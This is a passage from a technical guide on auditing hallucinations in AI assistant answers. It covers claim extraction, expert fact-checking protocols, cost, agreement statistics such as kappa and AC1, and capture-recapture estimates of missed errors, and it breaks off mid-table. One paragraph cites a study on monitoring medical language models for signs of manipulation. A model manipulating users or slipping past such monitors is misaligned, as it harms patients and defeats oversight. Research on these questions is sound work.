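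Splitting further has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California could eventually yield the claim "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (2024) reports that different extraction methods found an average of 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. If a biography contained four errors, each in a single claim, its error rate would be about 20% with the method that found the fewest claims and 12% with the one that found the most.

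In the audit of 200 answers, an extractor that split the same text into twice as many claims could halve the error rate from 5% to 2.5%. If whole sentences of two claims each were scored instead, the rate would be between 5% and 10%, depending on how often two errors share a sentence. Error rates from different extractors are therefore not comparable, and an auditor comparing two assistants should use the same extractor and instructions for both.

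Models can also easily raise their scores with trivial claims. *Core* (2024) found that scores of this kind are often too high for obvious or repetitive text. True but irrelevant claims have a similar effect. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to compare models trained to be more factual. Removing claims irrelevant to the question lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers.

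Some researchers have gone back to checking sentences instead of separate claims. The system in *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole and examines the parts only when a sentence is complicated. It checked about 18 sentences per answer, compared with 34 claims for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE. On sentences that both systems covered, it was better than VeriScore at classifying them as supported, contradicted or unresolved (57% against 52%, averaged over the three verdicts). The two systems did not differ significantly when judging only whether the evidence supported a sentence.

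Finer splitting doesn't reliably give better verdicts, and *The Warrant Gap* (2026) also concludes that neither extreme is ideal. For most audits, a sensible claim is the smallest statement a reader might rely on, including its conditions. "Adults should take no more than 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day without a prescription" is one claim by this standard, although it could be split into four.

### What separate claims miss

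An answer can mislead even if every claim extracted from it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this, MontageLie, from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model break each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up in the new order as a continuous story. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and later she goes out with John. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

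Zheng and colleagues measured how often evaluation methods scored a true summary above a shuffled one, where 50% is no better than guessing. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time. The best existing method, in which GPT-4o-mini read the whole text at once, reached 64%. Their own method, DoveScore, which also checks the order of events, reached 65%. The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better when they read the whole text. A better model would probably not help FActScore on this test, though, because FActScore discards the order of events before it starts checking.

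Strictly speaking, the shuffled stories contain false statements, because they imply the wrong order of events. An auditor can catch these by stating the order as a claim, such as "the patient's kidneys failed after she started taking ibuprofen".

Causal links disappear in the same way. Suppose the ibuprofen passage had said that the United States allowed sales without a prescription because Britain had done so. Both dates would pass, but nobody would check the invented reason. The list above therefore has a separate claim for "because". Links that run through a long argument are harder to write down, and even ElementCheck only partly covers causal claims and evidence spread over several paragraphs.

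Checking extracted claims doesn't detect omissions, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, took model answers to thousands of questions and made two altered copies of each, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information made false. For questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% for the originals, 82.8% for the copies missing the key fact, and 76.6% for the copies with it wrong. An answer about Geronimo that never named his tribe, when the user had asked for it, would therefore score about as well as one that did. Catching omissions requires a separate completeness score, and labelling each claim's importance would help with false key facts.

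### Comparing the list with the answer

Before anyone checks the facts, a person should compare a sample of the extracted claims with the original answers. It is best to read the answer first and mark every verifiable statement, because a reader who starts with the list is less likely to notice what it lacks. The reader then looks for three faults:

- **Missing claims:** a marked statement has no counterpart in the list.
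- **Distorted claims:** a claim says more than the answer did, or has lost a condition, a negation or a hedge.
- **Duplicated claims:** two entries would stand or fall on the same evidence.

Bulleted lists need extra care because an item's meaning can depend on its heading. If "lithium" is the sixth item under the heading "Do not combine with", an extractor that receives only the three preceding lines may be unable to determine whether the answer recommends lithium or warns against it.

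Suppose the reader compares 40 of the 200 answers with the 400 claims the extractor took from them, strikes out 20 duplicates and adds 40 missing claims. Checkers later find that 20 of the extractor's 400 claims are wrong, or 5%, including three of the duplicates. They also find that six of the 40 added claims are wrong. The corrected list has 420 claims and 23 errors, a rate of 5.5%. The rate rises because 15% of the missing claims were wrong. If they had been wrong as often as the other claims, leaving them out would hardly have changed the rate.

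Two people should do part of this work independently, since they may disagree about what counts as one claim. Pairs of annotators who worked through ten examples for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) struggled to agree on some steps, including splitting the text. Written rules with examples should help, particularly on when to split a sentence and how to handle advice.

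## How experts check a claim

After the claims are listed, an expert decides which are true. A pharmacist who reads that the FDA tells pregnant women to avoid ibuprofen from week 30 may remember that limit from training and accept the claim within seconds. A good protocol requires the pharmacist to look up the advice that applied on the day the model answered and record the source, so that someone else can repeat the check.

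### Preparing the checkers and the evidence

The auditor first assigns each claim to an expert, whose field should closely match the claim's subject. A cardiologist may know little about drugs in pregnancy, and a British pharmacist may not know what American regulators advise. Someone outside the field can easily check a dose against the limit for the wrong type of tablet, and so mark a correct claim as wrong or miss a real error.

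Specialists should also help choose the questions. For a case study, Norman and colleagues wrote the election questions with a political practitioner. They wrote the medical questions themselves from public material, and a physician then supplied plausible diagnoses. One question was whether joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers meant psoriatic arthritis, which no doctor could settle without examining the patient. They concluded that hallucination figures lack validity when experts are not involved in the early stages.

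Next, the checkers practise on examples, especially borderline ones. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how four AI assistants answer questions about the news. For this test, 271 journalists received written and video briefings with examples of the difference between a minor problem and a significant one (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

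Without such practice, checkers set their own thresholds. One might accept "ibuprofen is a strong painkiller" as true, another might call it an opinion, and a third might compare ibuprofen with morphine and call the claim false. Under the instructions for JSFactCheckBench, a set of checked claims that Niwa and colleagues released in October 2026, a phrase such as "a large budget" counts as impossible to judge unless the claim also gives a figure or a standard of comparison.

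The auditor then hides which model wrote each answer, because a checker who expects one assistant to be unreliable may search longer for its mistakes and so find more, even if its answers are no worse. The EBU anonymised the assistants in its study, but an experienced checker might still recognise some by their style. Participating broadcasters often described ChatGPT's and Perplexity's answers as longer and more detailed, with more headings and lists. Mixing answers from several models in random order helps.

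Every claim also needs a reference date, so that the checker knows which day's facts to judge it against. In late May 2025, ChatGPT told Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, that Pope Francis led the Catholic Church. Francis had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The same answer would have been correct in March, so a checker can't judge it without knowing when the assistant gave it. It would also be a mistake to mark an answer wrong because of events that happened after it. The EBU marked every answer with its date and told the journalists to judge it by the facts on that day.

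Finally, the auditor lists the sources that can settle a claim. Otherwise one checker may rely on the regulator and another on a health blog that contains the same mistake as the answer. For medicines, the list might include approved product information, regulators' safety notices and systematic reviews, with a rule that a newer notice outranks an older leaflet.

A checker has to look at the date and nature of a page as well as whether the website is trusted. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk with material from a satirical segment on Radio France. Any list of trusted websites would probably include both broadcasters, so checking against one would probably not have caught either error.

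### From the search to the verdict

The checker should search even when the answer seems obvious, and should leave the doubtful detail out of the query. A search for "ibuprofen pregnancy week 30" will favour pages that mention week 30, including the older warning. "FDA ibuprofen pregnancy advice" is better. Niwa and colleagues' instructions include a model query for checking a claim that an earthquake had a magnitude of 7.6, and it is worded as a search for the magnitude, without the number.

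A checker who doesn't search independently depends on whatever the assistant cited. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI tools that American lawyers use for research. One of them, Lexis+ AI, answered a question about abortion law with a link to a real case that no court had overturned. But the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A checker who only confirmed that the linked case existed would have accepted a legal test that no longer applied.

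When the checker finds decisive evidence, they record the link, the exact passage and the date of the search, and preferably save a copy of the page. Without the passage, a second checker has to repeat the search, and nobody can tell whether two checkers disagree about the facts or read different pages.

The checker labels each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence". If the only options were true and false, the checker would have to guess when there wasn't enough evidence. If the claim is contradicted, the checker also marks the words that are wrong. Niwa and colleagues' annotators marked the smallest passage that someone would have to rewrite to make the whole claim correct. Without these marks, two checkers may call the same claim wrong for different reasons, and the auditor who judges how serious the error is won't know exactly which words are wrong.

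The completed record for the ibuprofen claim might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Since 2020, the FDA has told pregnant women to avoid ibuprofen from week 30 |
| Reference date | 10 November 2026 |
| Source | FDA safety communication, 15 October 2020 |
| Passage relied on | The recommendation to avoid drugs of this type from about week 20 |
| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Wrong words | "week 30" |

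### A worked case: JSFactCheckBench

Niwa and colleagues built their benchmark to test automatic fact-checkers, but their method for producing the correct verdicts is a useful model for an audit. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance is free. They collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A small language model split the 170 answers into claims, and 1,913 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unreadable fragments.

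A model wrote a search query for each claim. The researchers kept up to ten results from an allowlist of 1,397 domains, mostly those of government bodies, universities, companies, news organisations and sites that Japanese Wikipedia often cites. They excluded two fact-checking websites whose articles might have revealed the verdict. An audit has less reason to exclude such sites, as long as the checker reads the evidence behind their conclusions.

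Three annotators from a professional annotation company then checked all the claims and labelled how each one related to the question. For the ambulance question, "calling an ambulance is generally free" is a direct answer, while "treatment at the hospital may cost money" is an aside.

| Verdict | Direct answers | Asides | Unrelated | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 625 | 54 | 929 (48.6%) |
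| Contradicted | 70 | 172 | 8 | 250 (13.1%) |
| Not enough evidence | 140 | 345 | 74 | 559 (29.2%) |
| Impossible to judge, such as opinions | 23 | 108 | 44 | 175 (9.1%) |
| Total | 483 | 1,250 | 180 | 1,913 |

Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, so an overall error rate mainly describes the asides. In this sample, about 22% of the claims that the annotators could settle were wrong, both among direct answers and among asides. But a reader who asks whether an ambulance is free will suffer more from a wrong answer to that question than from a wrong aside.

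These figures do not show how often current assistants are wrong, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the questions came from known misinformation. Also, unless a claim specified a time, the annotators judged it as of the day the researchers collected the evidence (for example, 15 February 2026), whereas an audit would use the day the model answered. The later date suits a test of fact-checkers, but it would overstate how often the models were wrong wherever the facts had changed in between.

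The search procedure probably contributed to the large share of claims without enough evidence. All but two claims had at least one page, and the average was 9.4 pages per claim, but the pages for each claim came from a single query. The annotators read them in order and stopped once they could decide, so they could have missed a conflicting page further down. They could not use pages that required payment or a login. The researchers also excluded PDF files because long documents would take too much time. Excluding PDFs from a medicines audit would rule out many patient leaflets and much of the regulators' guidance.

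To test the labels, two more annotators independently checked 50 of the claims, and both agreed with the original verdict on 94% of them. However, the new annotators received the passage that had decided the original verdict, so they tested whether the first annotators had read the evidence correctly, not whether the first annotators had found the right evidence.

### What the checking costs

The annotation cost about $7.50 a claim, or $2.50 for each of the three judgements, and each judgement took about three minutes. At these rates, checking the 2,000 claims in the medicines audit would cost about $15,000 and take about 300 hours.

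That figure is probably too low for medicines. The Japanese annotators were professional annotators, not subject specialists, although medicine and health was the most common topic. Their work cost about 50 dollars an hour. At that rate, if three pharmacists each needed ten minutes per claim, the audit would cost 50,000 dollars, or more if their rate were higher.

An auditor with less money could give every claim to one trained generalist and send only some of them to pharmacists. Suppose the generalist finds 1,600 claims supported, 100 contradicted and 300 without enough evidence. Two pharmacists could then review all 400 doubtful claims and a random 160 of the supported ones. At the same rates and times, the generalist would cost 5,000 dollars and the pharmacists about 9,300, a little less in total than the Japanese method. Without the random sample, nobody would look for errors that the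 generalist missed.

### When one checker finds evidence and the others do not

Niwa and colleagues used an unusual rule to combine the three annotators' judgements. If one annotator marked a claim as supported or contradicted and the other two found too little evidence, the first annotator's label stood, on the reasoning that this person had found a decisive passage the others missed. If annotators disagreed about whether the claim was supported or contradicted, the majority decided. A claim was therefore normally labelled "not enough evidence" only if none of the three could settle it.

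Compared with a majority vote, this rule can only increase the number of contradicted claims. Suppose three checkers examine the 2,000 claims about medicines, and a majority vote would give 1,700 supported, 80 contradicted and 220 without enough evidence. For 120 of those 220, one checker found a decisive passage, which supported the claim in 100 cases and contradicted it in 20.

| | Majority vote | Evidence overrides |
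|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,700 | 1,800 |
| Contradicted | 80 | 100 |
| Not enough evidence | 220 | 100 |
| Contradicted, as a share of all claims | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Contradicted, as a share of settled claims | 4.5% | 5.3% |

The figure in the last row can rise or fall. If all 120 passages had supported their claims, the share of settled claims that were wrong would have fallen to 4.2%.

The rule also gives more weight to individual mistakes. Suppose 200 claims have no decisive evidence, and each of three checkers has a 1% chance on each claim of misreading an irrelevant page as a contradiction. About six claims would be wrongly marked as contradicted, enough to add 0.3 percentage points to the error rate. A majority vote would wrongly mark almost none. Checkers can also mistake a loosely related page for support, which would hide errors or lower the error rate among settled claims.

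When only one checker finds a piece of evidence, it would be safer to treat it as a reason to recheck the claim. The auditor can show the passage to the other two checkers and ask whether it changes their verdict. This keeps the benefit of the extra search and takes only a few minutes per claim.

### The protocol in three professions

Three well-known studies applied parts of this protocol to specialist questions, but they counted such different things that their results are not a sound basis for ranking the professions.

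| | Specialists in 32 fields | Legal research | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertQA* | Magesh and colleagues | EBU |
| Who checked | 484 specialists | The research team | 271 journalists |
| Questions | 2,177, written by the specialists | 202, fixed in advance | 30 shared questions, based on what audiences search for |
| Systems | GPT-4 with and without search, Bing Chat | Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, GPT-4 | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity |
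| What they judged | Each sentence | Whole answers | Whole answers |
| Main result | Just over half of sentences "definitely correct" | Legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions | 45% of answers had a significant problem |

ExpertQA matches experts to subjects most closely. Each participant had formal training and at least three years' work in a field, wrote questions from it, and judged answers to those questions. But Malaviya and colleagues asked for difficult questions that the experts had come across at work or were curious about, so some experts presumably did not know the answers to their own questions.

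The specialists also had instructions to spend no more than two or three minutes verifying each claim, using their own knowledge, the evidence the system supplied and a little browsing. They rated each claim on a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". In many fields, they rated more than 85% of claims as definitely or probably correct. Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge that the much lower share of "definitely correct" ratings may reflect the time limit as much as the quality of the answers.

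Only one specialist judged each answer. Malaviya and colleagues rechecked answers to 60 questions in medicine and 60 in engineering, where they had expertise, and for most types of label they agreed with the specialist over 85% of the time. They did not recheck answers in the other 30 fields.

One of the problems that the specialists found in 2023 has persisted, although the versions of GPT-4 and Bing Chat tested then are long out of date. Without search, GPT-4 often cited plausible websites whose pages were unrelated to the claim. In the 2026 HalluHard tests, even Claude Opus 4.5 with web search often cited sources that did not support its claims.

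Magesh and colleagues registered their legal questions before the test, so they could not select the ones that produced the most errors. They labeled each answer for correctness, and any false information made the whole answer incorrect. If an answer was correct, they also labeled whether its citations supported it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that did not support it.

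This definition is stricter than the one LexisNexis used when it advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. That claim could be true if every link led to a real document, whatever the document said. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the tool cited a real case that another judge had decided.

Lexis+ AI performed best, with 65% of its answers accurate and properly cited, compared with 42% for Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool also hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal products. Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate partly because more than 60% of its responses were incomplete, meaning that it refused to answer or gave no citations. Hallucinations made up more than two-fifths of its remaining responses.

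All three legal products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, so the figures do not describe its current product. More recent general models still make many legal errors, as GPT-5.2's HalluHard results show. Those results are not directly comparable with the earlier figures, because HalluHard reports the share of claims with errors, while Magesh and colleagues counted answers.

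People judged more answers in the news study than in either of the other two. Broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages put the same 30 questions to the assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The journalists assessed 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and any opinions the assistant had added to the broadcaster's reporting.

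The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) puts the share of misrepresented news at 45%. This is misleading as a measure of false claims because the most common significant problem was sourcing, at 31%, and an answer without a direct link to a source counted towards that figure even if everything in it was true. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Overall, 20% of answers had significant inaccuracies, with a range of 18% to 22% across the assistants.

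Even the 20% figure could be too low. After the journalists finished, project teams reviewed every significant problem to confirm that the evidence was clear and the category correct. Such a review can remove false alarms but will rarely find errors the journalists missed. Some journalists also reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, whereas the specialists in ExpertQA spent an average of 14 minutes on each answer, including rewriting it.

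The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to be due to chance alone. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so accuracy may not have improved. The BBC also switched from mostly paid versions to free ones and changed the questions between rounds.

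Later tests have been more favourable to chatbots, but they covered different things. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots did better than the search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). NPR found that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact found in 2026 that an assistant can be good at rejecting false premises and still give out-of-date answers to ordinary questions.

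### Disputed claims

When two checkers disagree, they should first compare the passages they recorded. They may have read different pages, or one may have missed a condition. Niwa and colleagues' rules settled 98% of the verdicts automatically, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

Some disagreements between checkers remain because experts in the field disagree. If each checker has a good, current source, the auditor should record the claim as disputed, since a two-to-one vote would hide the disagreement. If 100 of the 2,000 claims are wrong and another 40 are disputed, the auditor can report that 5% are wrong and 2% disputed. The error rate would then be at most 7%, which is the rate if every disputed claim is false.

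The verdict often depends on a claim's exact wording. Packets commonly suggest taking ibuprofen with food, but there is little evidence from trials that food protects the stomach from bleeding. The claim that packets give this advice is therefore supported, while the claim that food prevents bleeding lacks enough evidence. If the assistant wrote that all experts agree food prevents bleeding, a checker could find specialists who doubt it and mark the claim as contradicted.

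The right answer to a legal question can depend on the court, because federal appeals courts in the United States sometimes interpret the same law differently. Magesh and colleagues included questions about such splits. An answer that presents one court's view as national law is wrong, even though it would be right in part of the country.

### Missing evidence

A verdict of "not enough evidence" can mean that the claim is obscure, that the checker searched badly, or that the assistant made it up. The verdict alone does not distinguish these, so the record should list where the checker looked.

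This matters most for fabrications. The ibuprofen answer includes an invented 2018 trial in Bergen. A checker would find no source contradicting it, because nobody had any reason to write that the trial did not happen. Under Niwa and colleagues' guidelines, the checker would therefore mark the claim as "not enough evidence", and an error rate based only on contradicted claims would leave it out.

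The guidelines are more lenient with claims that something did not happen. If an answer says that Japan's weather agency has not made a certain announcement, and none of the collected pages mentions one, the claim counts as supported. Checkers may therefore miss a false claim either because no page denies the event it reports or because the search did not find the event it denies.

A better rule accounts for how complete the sources are. A comprehensive legal database should contain any published opinion by a federal judge, so a thorough search that finds nothing is strong evidence that an assistant invented the case. Trial registers are less complete, especially for small or old studies. For the Bergen trial, the checker should search the main registers and journal databases, look for any authors the answer names, and mark the trial as an apparent fabrication if nothing is found. The auditor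 can count apparent fabrications separately from claims that merely lack evidence.

### Claims that later became false

The FDA issued its warning about week 20 on 15 October 2020. An assistant that gave the older limit of week 30 in September 2020 reported the advice correctly, so the verdict should remain "supported" no matter how much later the answer is checked. An auditor who wants to know whether the answer is safe to reuse today needs a second verdict with a new date, and the first should stay in the record.

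Evidence about a claim can change even when the underlying fact stays the same. In 2023, an FDA advisory committee concluded that phenylephrine, a common ingredient in cold remedies, doesn't relieve a blocked nose when taken by mouth at the usual dose. Presumably it had never worked, but regulators had long accepted that it did. An auditor who judges a 2019 answer by the evidence available in 2019 would mark the claim that it works as supported. Calling that claim a hallucination would be misleading, but the auditor should note that it has since proved false, because the old answer will still mislead anyone who reads it now.

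Researchers who plan to reuse a set of checked claims need to update it regularly for the same reason. Niwa and colleagues estimate that the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time, and that more than half of those can change within a year. If someone tests a new model against the old verdicts without giving it the reference date, correct answers could be marked wrong because they reflect more recent facts than the answer key.

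## Measuring how often the experts are wrong

Researchers often support expert verdicts by having two people check the same claims and reporting how often they agree. High agreement does not show that the verdicts are right, because two people can miss the same error. For example, two pharmacists who both rely on the FDA's old week-30 limit for ibuprofen in pregnancy will agree on the wrong verdict.

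Suppose two experts separately check the same 1,000 claims from the medicines audit. Each flags 50 claims as wrong, and 30 claims appear on both lists:

| | Expert B flags | Expert B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Expert A accepts | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The experts agree on 960 claims, or 96%. But neither expert flagged 930 of those, and two careless checkers who accepted nearly every claim would also agree most of the time. Agreement is much lower on flagged claims. Of the 50 that one expert flagged, the other flagged only 30, or 60%.

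### Kappa, alpha and rare errors

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. If each expert flagged 5% of claims at random, both would flag the same claim 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would accept it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree on 90.5% of claims. That leaves 9.5 points for agreement beyond chance, of which these experts achieved 5.5:

κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

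A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement relative to chance, and it works for any number of checkers, even when some verdicts are missing. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Here it is also 0.58.

Kappa tends to fall when errors are rare, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements use up most of the remaining room. Take two checkers who each catch 90% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of true claims, and whose mistakes are independent:

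| Share of claims that are wrong | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 50% | 0.78 |
| 5% | 95% | 88% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 96% | 94% | 0.27 |

The checkers are equally good in every row, but on the conventional scale for kappa their agreement would be "substantial" in the first row and only "fair" in the last. Real data shows the same mismatch between the two measures. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators label claims in several ways. The annotators agreed on 84% of one set of labels, with a kappa of 0.54, and on 82% of another, with a higher kappa of 0.64.

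Rarity can also be wrongly blamed for a low kappa. In *What the model knows but does not say*, a November 2026 study of ways to monitor medical language models by Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, two physicians and a model judge checked the same 234 answers for signs of manipulation. Each physician agreed with the model on about 82% of answers, but kappa was only 0.36 for one physician and 0.26 for the other. The study attributes these low kappas to the small number of flagged answers rather than to genuine disagreement. However, the two physicians agreed with each other on 93.6% of those answers, with a kappa of 0.78. Chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, was about 71% for the two physicians and between 71% and 76% for each physician and the model, so rarity explains little of the gap. The gap arose mainly because each physician disagreed with the model on more than 40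 answers, while the physicians disagreed with each other on 15.

Kappa can be negative even when experts usually agree. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, had experts review an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. More than one expert reviewed 82 of the answers, and they agreed on whether the answer was free of hallucinations in 74% of cases, but kappa was below zero. Einarsson and colleagues therefore rely on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when nearly every verdict is the same.

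The negative kappa is informative for an auditor looking for errors. If each answer had two reviewers, they disagreed on about 21 answers and both flagged one or two at most, so when one expert saw a hallucination, the other almost never did. AC1 tends to stay high despite such disagreement. It would be 0.96 for the two medicines experts, although they disagreed on 40 of the 70 claims that at least one of them flagged. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports 0.93 for AC2, a related coefficient for rating scales, on a scale where two legal annotators gave the same score only 64% of the time. AC2 was that high partly because it gives credit for near misses. Publishing the four counts in the table is safer, because readers can calculate any of these coefficients from them.

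### Estimating the errors that both experts missed

The same counts give an estimate of how many errors neither expert found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. George Pólya's *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) applied the same reasoning to misprints, and software engineers have used it since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

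Expert A found 30 of the 50 errors on expert B's list, or 60%. If A is just as good at finding the errors that B missed, then A's 50 errors are about 60% of the total:

50 × 50 / 30 ≈ 83 errors.

Together the experts found 70 errors (50 + 50 − 30), so about 13 of the estimated 83 remain among the 930 claims that both accepted. The estimated error rate is 8.3%, whereas either expert working alone would have reported 5%. The 95% margin on the estimated total, from chance alone, is roughly 11 errors in either direction.

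The experts do not have to be equally skilled. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) assumes that one reader finds a share *p* of the *e* errors and the other finds a share *q*. If they work independently, their lists contain about *pe* and *qe* errors, with about *pqe* errors on both. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of shared errors gives an estimate of *e*, whatever the values of *p* and *q*.

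The estimate requires the experts to work independently. If they compared notes and 45 of their 50 flags matched, kappa would rise to 0.89 and the formula would give a total of 56, but together they would have found only 55 errors instead of 70. Experts who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors. If both rely on the same outdated leaflet, the errors it leads them to miss will appear on neither list, and the formula will leave them out.

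The formula also assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the 1,000 claims contain 42 easy errors, of which each expert catches 80%, and 83 hard ones, of which each catches 20%. Each expert would still flag about 50 claims, with an overlap of about 30, so the formula would again give 83. The true total would be 125, and 55 errors would have escaped both experts instead of 13. A medicines audit could well have this mix of errors, since wrong doses may be easy to find and fabricated trials hard.

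False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Biologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and record a "ghost", an animal that does not exist and so cannot be recaptured. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how ghosts inflate the population estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. Likewise, if five of the 20 claims that only A flagged and five of the 20 that only B flagged were true, the corrected lists would have 45 errors each and the estimate would fall to 68.

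In software inspections, the tendency to underestimate has usually been stronger. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the number of remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Few audits have the budget for four experts per claim. An auditor with two should first remove the false alarms and then treat the estimate as a probable minimum.

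### Hidden test claims and the DeepFact study

A more direct way to measure an expert's accuracy is to include claims whose verdicts the auditor already knows among those the expert checks. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used hidden test claims like these to study "deep research" reports, the long, referenced reports that AI agents write after searching the web.

The researchers recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author paper on the subject they would check. Each expert wrote six research questions, AI systems wrote reports answering them, and the expert chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. Since the test set has 15 reports, there were apparently only five experts. The researchers picked about 40 claims from each report for checking, favouring those central to the argument or flagged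 as doubtful by an automatic checker.

Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were hidden tests. The experts knew the set included them, but not which claims they were, and had to pass them to receive full pay. Of these tests, 23 were true, narrow claims clearly supported by their citations. The other 120 were real sentences that the researchers had altered to make them false. In one, they swapped two papers, so that each was credited with the other's finding. In another, they changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they described a factor associated with better listening scores as the primary factor.

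Working alone, the experts gave the right verdict on 87 of the 143 hidden claims, or 60.8%, although they had reported high confidence. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%.

That comparison shows how much the figure depends on the mix of hidden claims. With so many falsified claims, the score mostly measures how often experts notice planted errors. If they judged all 23 true claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 falsified ones, or 53%. If they got every true claim wrong, which is hardly plausible, they caught 73%. If experts who accept every true claim and catch 53% of the false ones checked the medicines audit, where 5% of claims are wrong, they would be right about 98% of the claims but still miss nearly half of the errors.

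So the study is good evidence that specialists overlook many subtle errors in long technical reports, but it does not mean that 39% of ordinary expert verdicts are wrong. Planted errors may also be harder or easier to find than natural ones. Huang and colleagues based theirs on mistakes AI systems made in a pilot, but few checkers would notice a swapped citation without opening both papers.

The experts then went through three rounds of what Huang and colleagues call "audit-then-score". In each round, a fact-checking agent gave its own verdict on the claims and submitted evidence where it disagreed with the current verdict. The expert then decided whether that evidence was stronger than the existing case. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The "four rounds" in the paper's summary include the first, unaided one. The agents also improved between rounds, and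 the last ran on GPT-5.

The published percentages for the first audit round convert into these counts:

| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Hidden claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| **Total** | | **143** | **115** |

The agent alone was right on 104 claims (73%). The experts were right on 80%, so they would have done worse if they had always deferred to the agent. They accepted most of the correct challenges and rejected most of the wrong ones.

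It is less clear how much of the total rise came from the agents' evidence. The experts returned to the same claims in every round, and Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that rechecked its verdicts without an agent. Part of the gain could have come from greater familiarity with the reports, or just from a second look. The experts cannot have memorised the answers, because they did not learn which claims were hidden tests until the end. When an expert and the agent agreed on a claim, there was no dispute to give the expert a reason to reconsider it. The table therefore does not show that a second look had no effect, even though the experts corrected none of the 16 claims that the agent also got wrong.

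Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 15 reports to test whether the gains depended on a few unusual ones. The last round's gain of about 5 points held up, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.9. But because there were only about five experts, other specialists could have quite different results.

The three audit rounds together took about a third of the total expert time, less than the original checking. The number of claims that needed an expert's attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182.

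### Comparing the remedies

An auditor has four main ways to find or measure the experts' mistakes. The table shows the extra work each requires for 1,000 claims, at ten minutes per verdict. It assumes 100 hidden test claims and a model that disputes 69 of one expert's verdicts.

| Remedy | Extra verdicts | Hours | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
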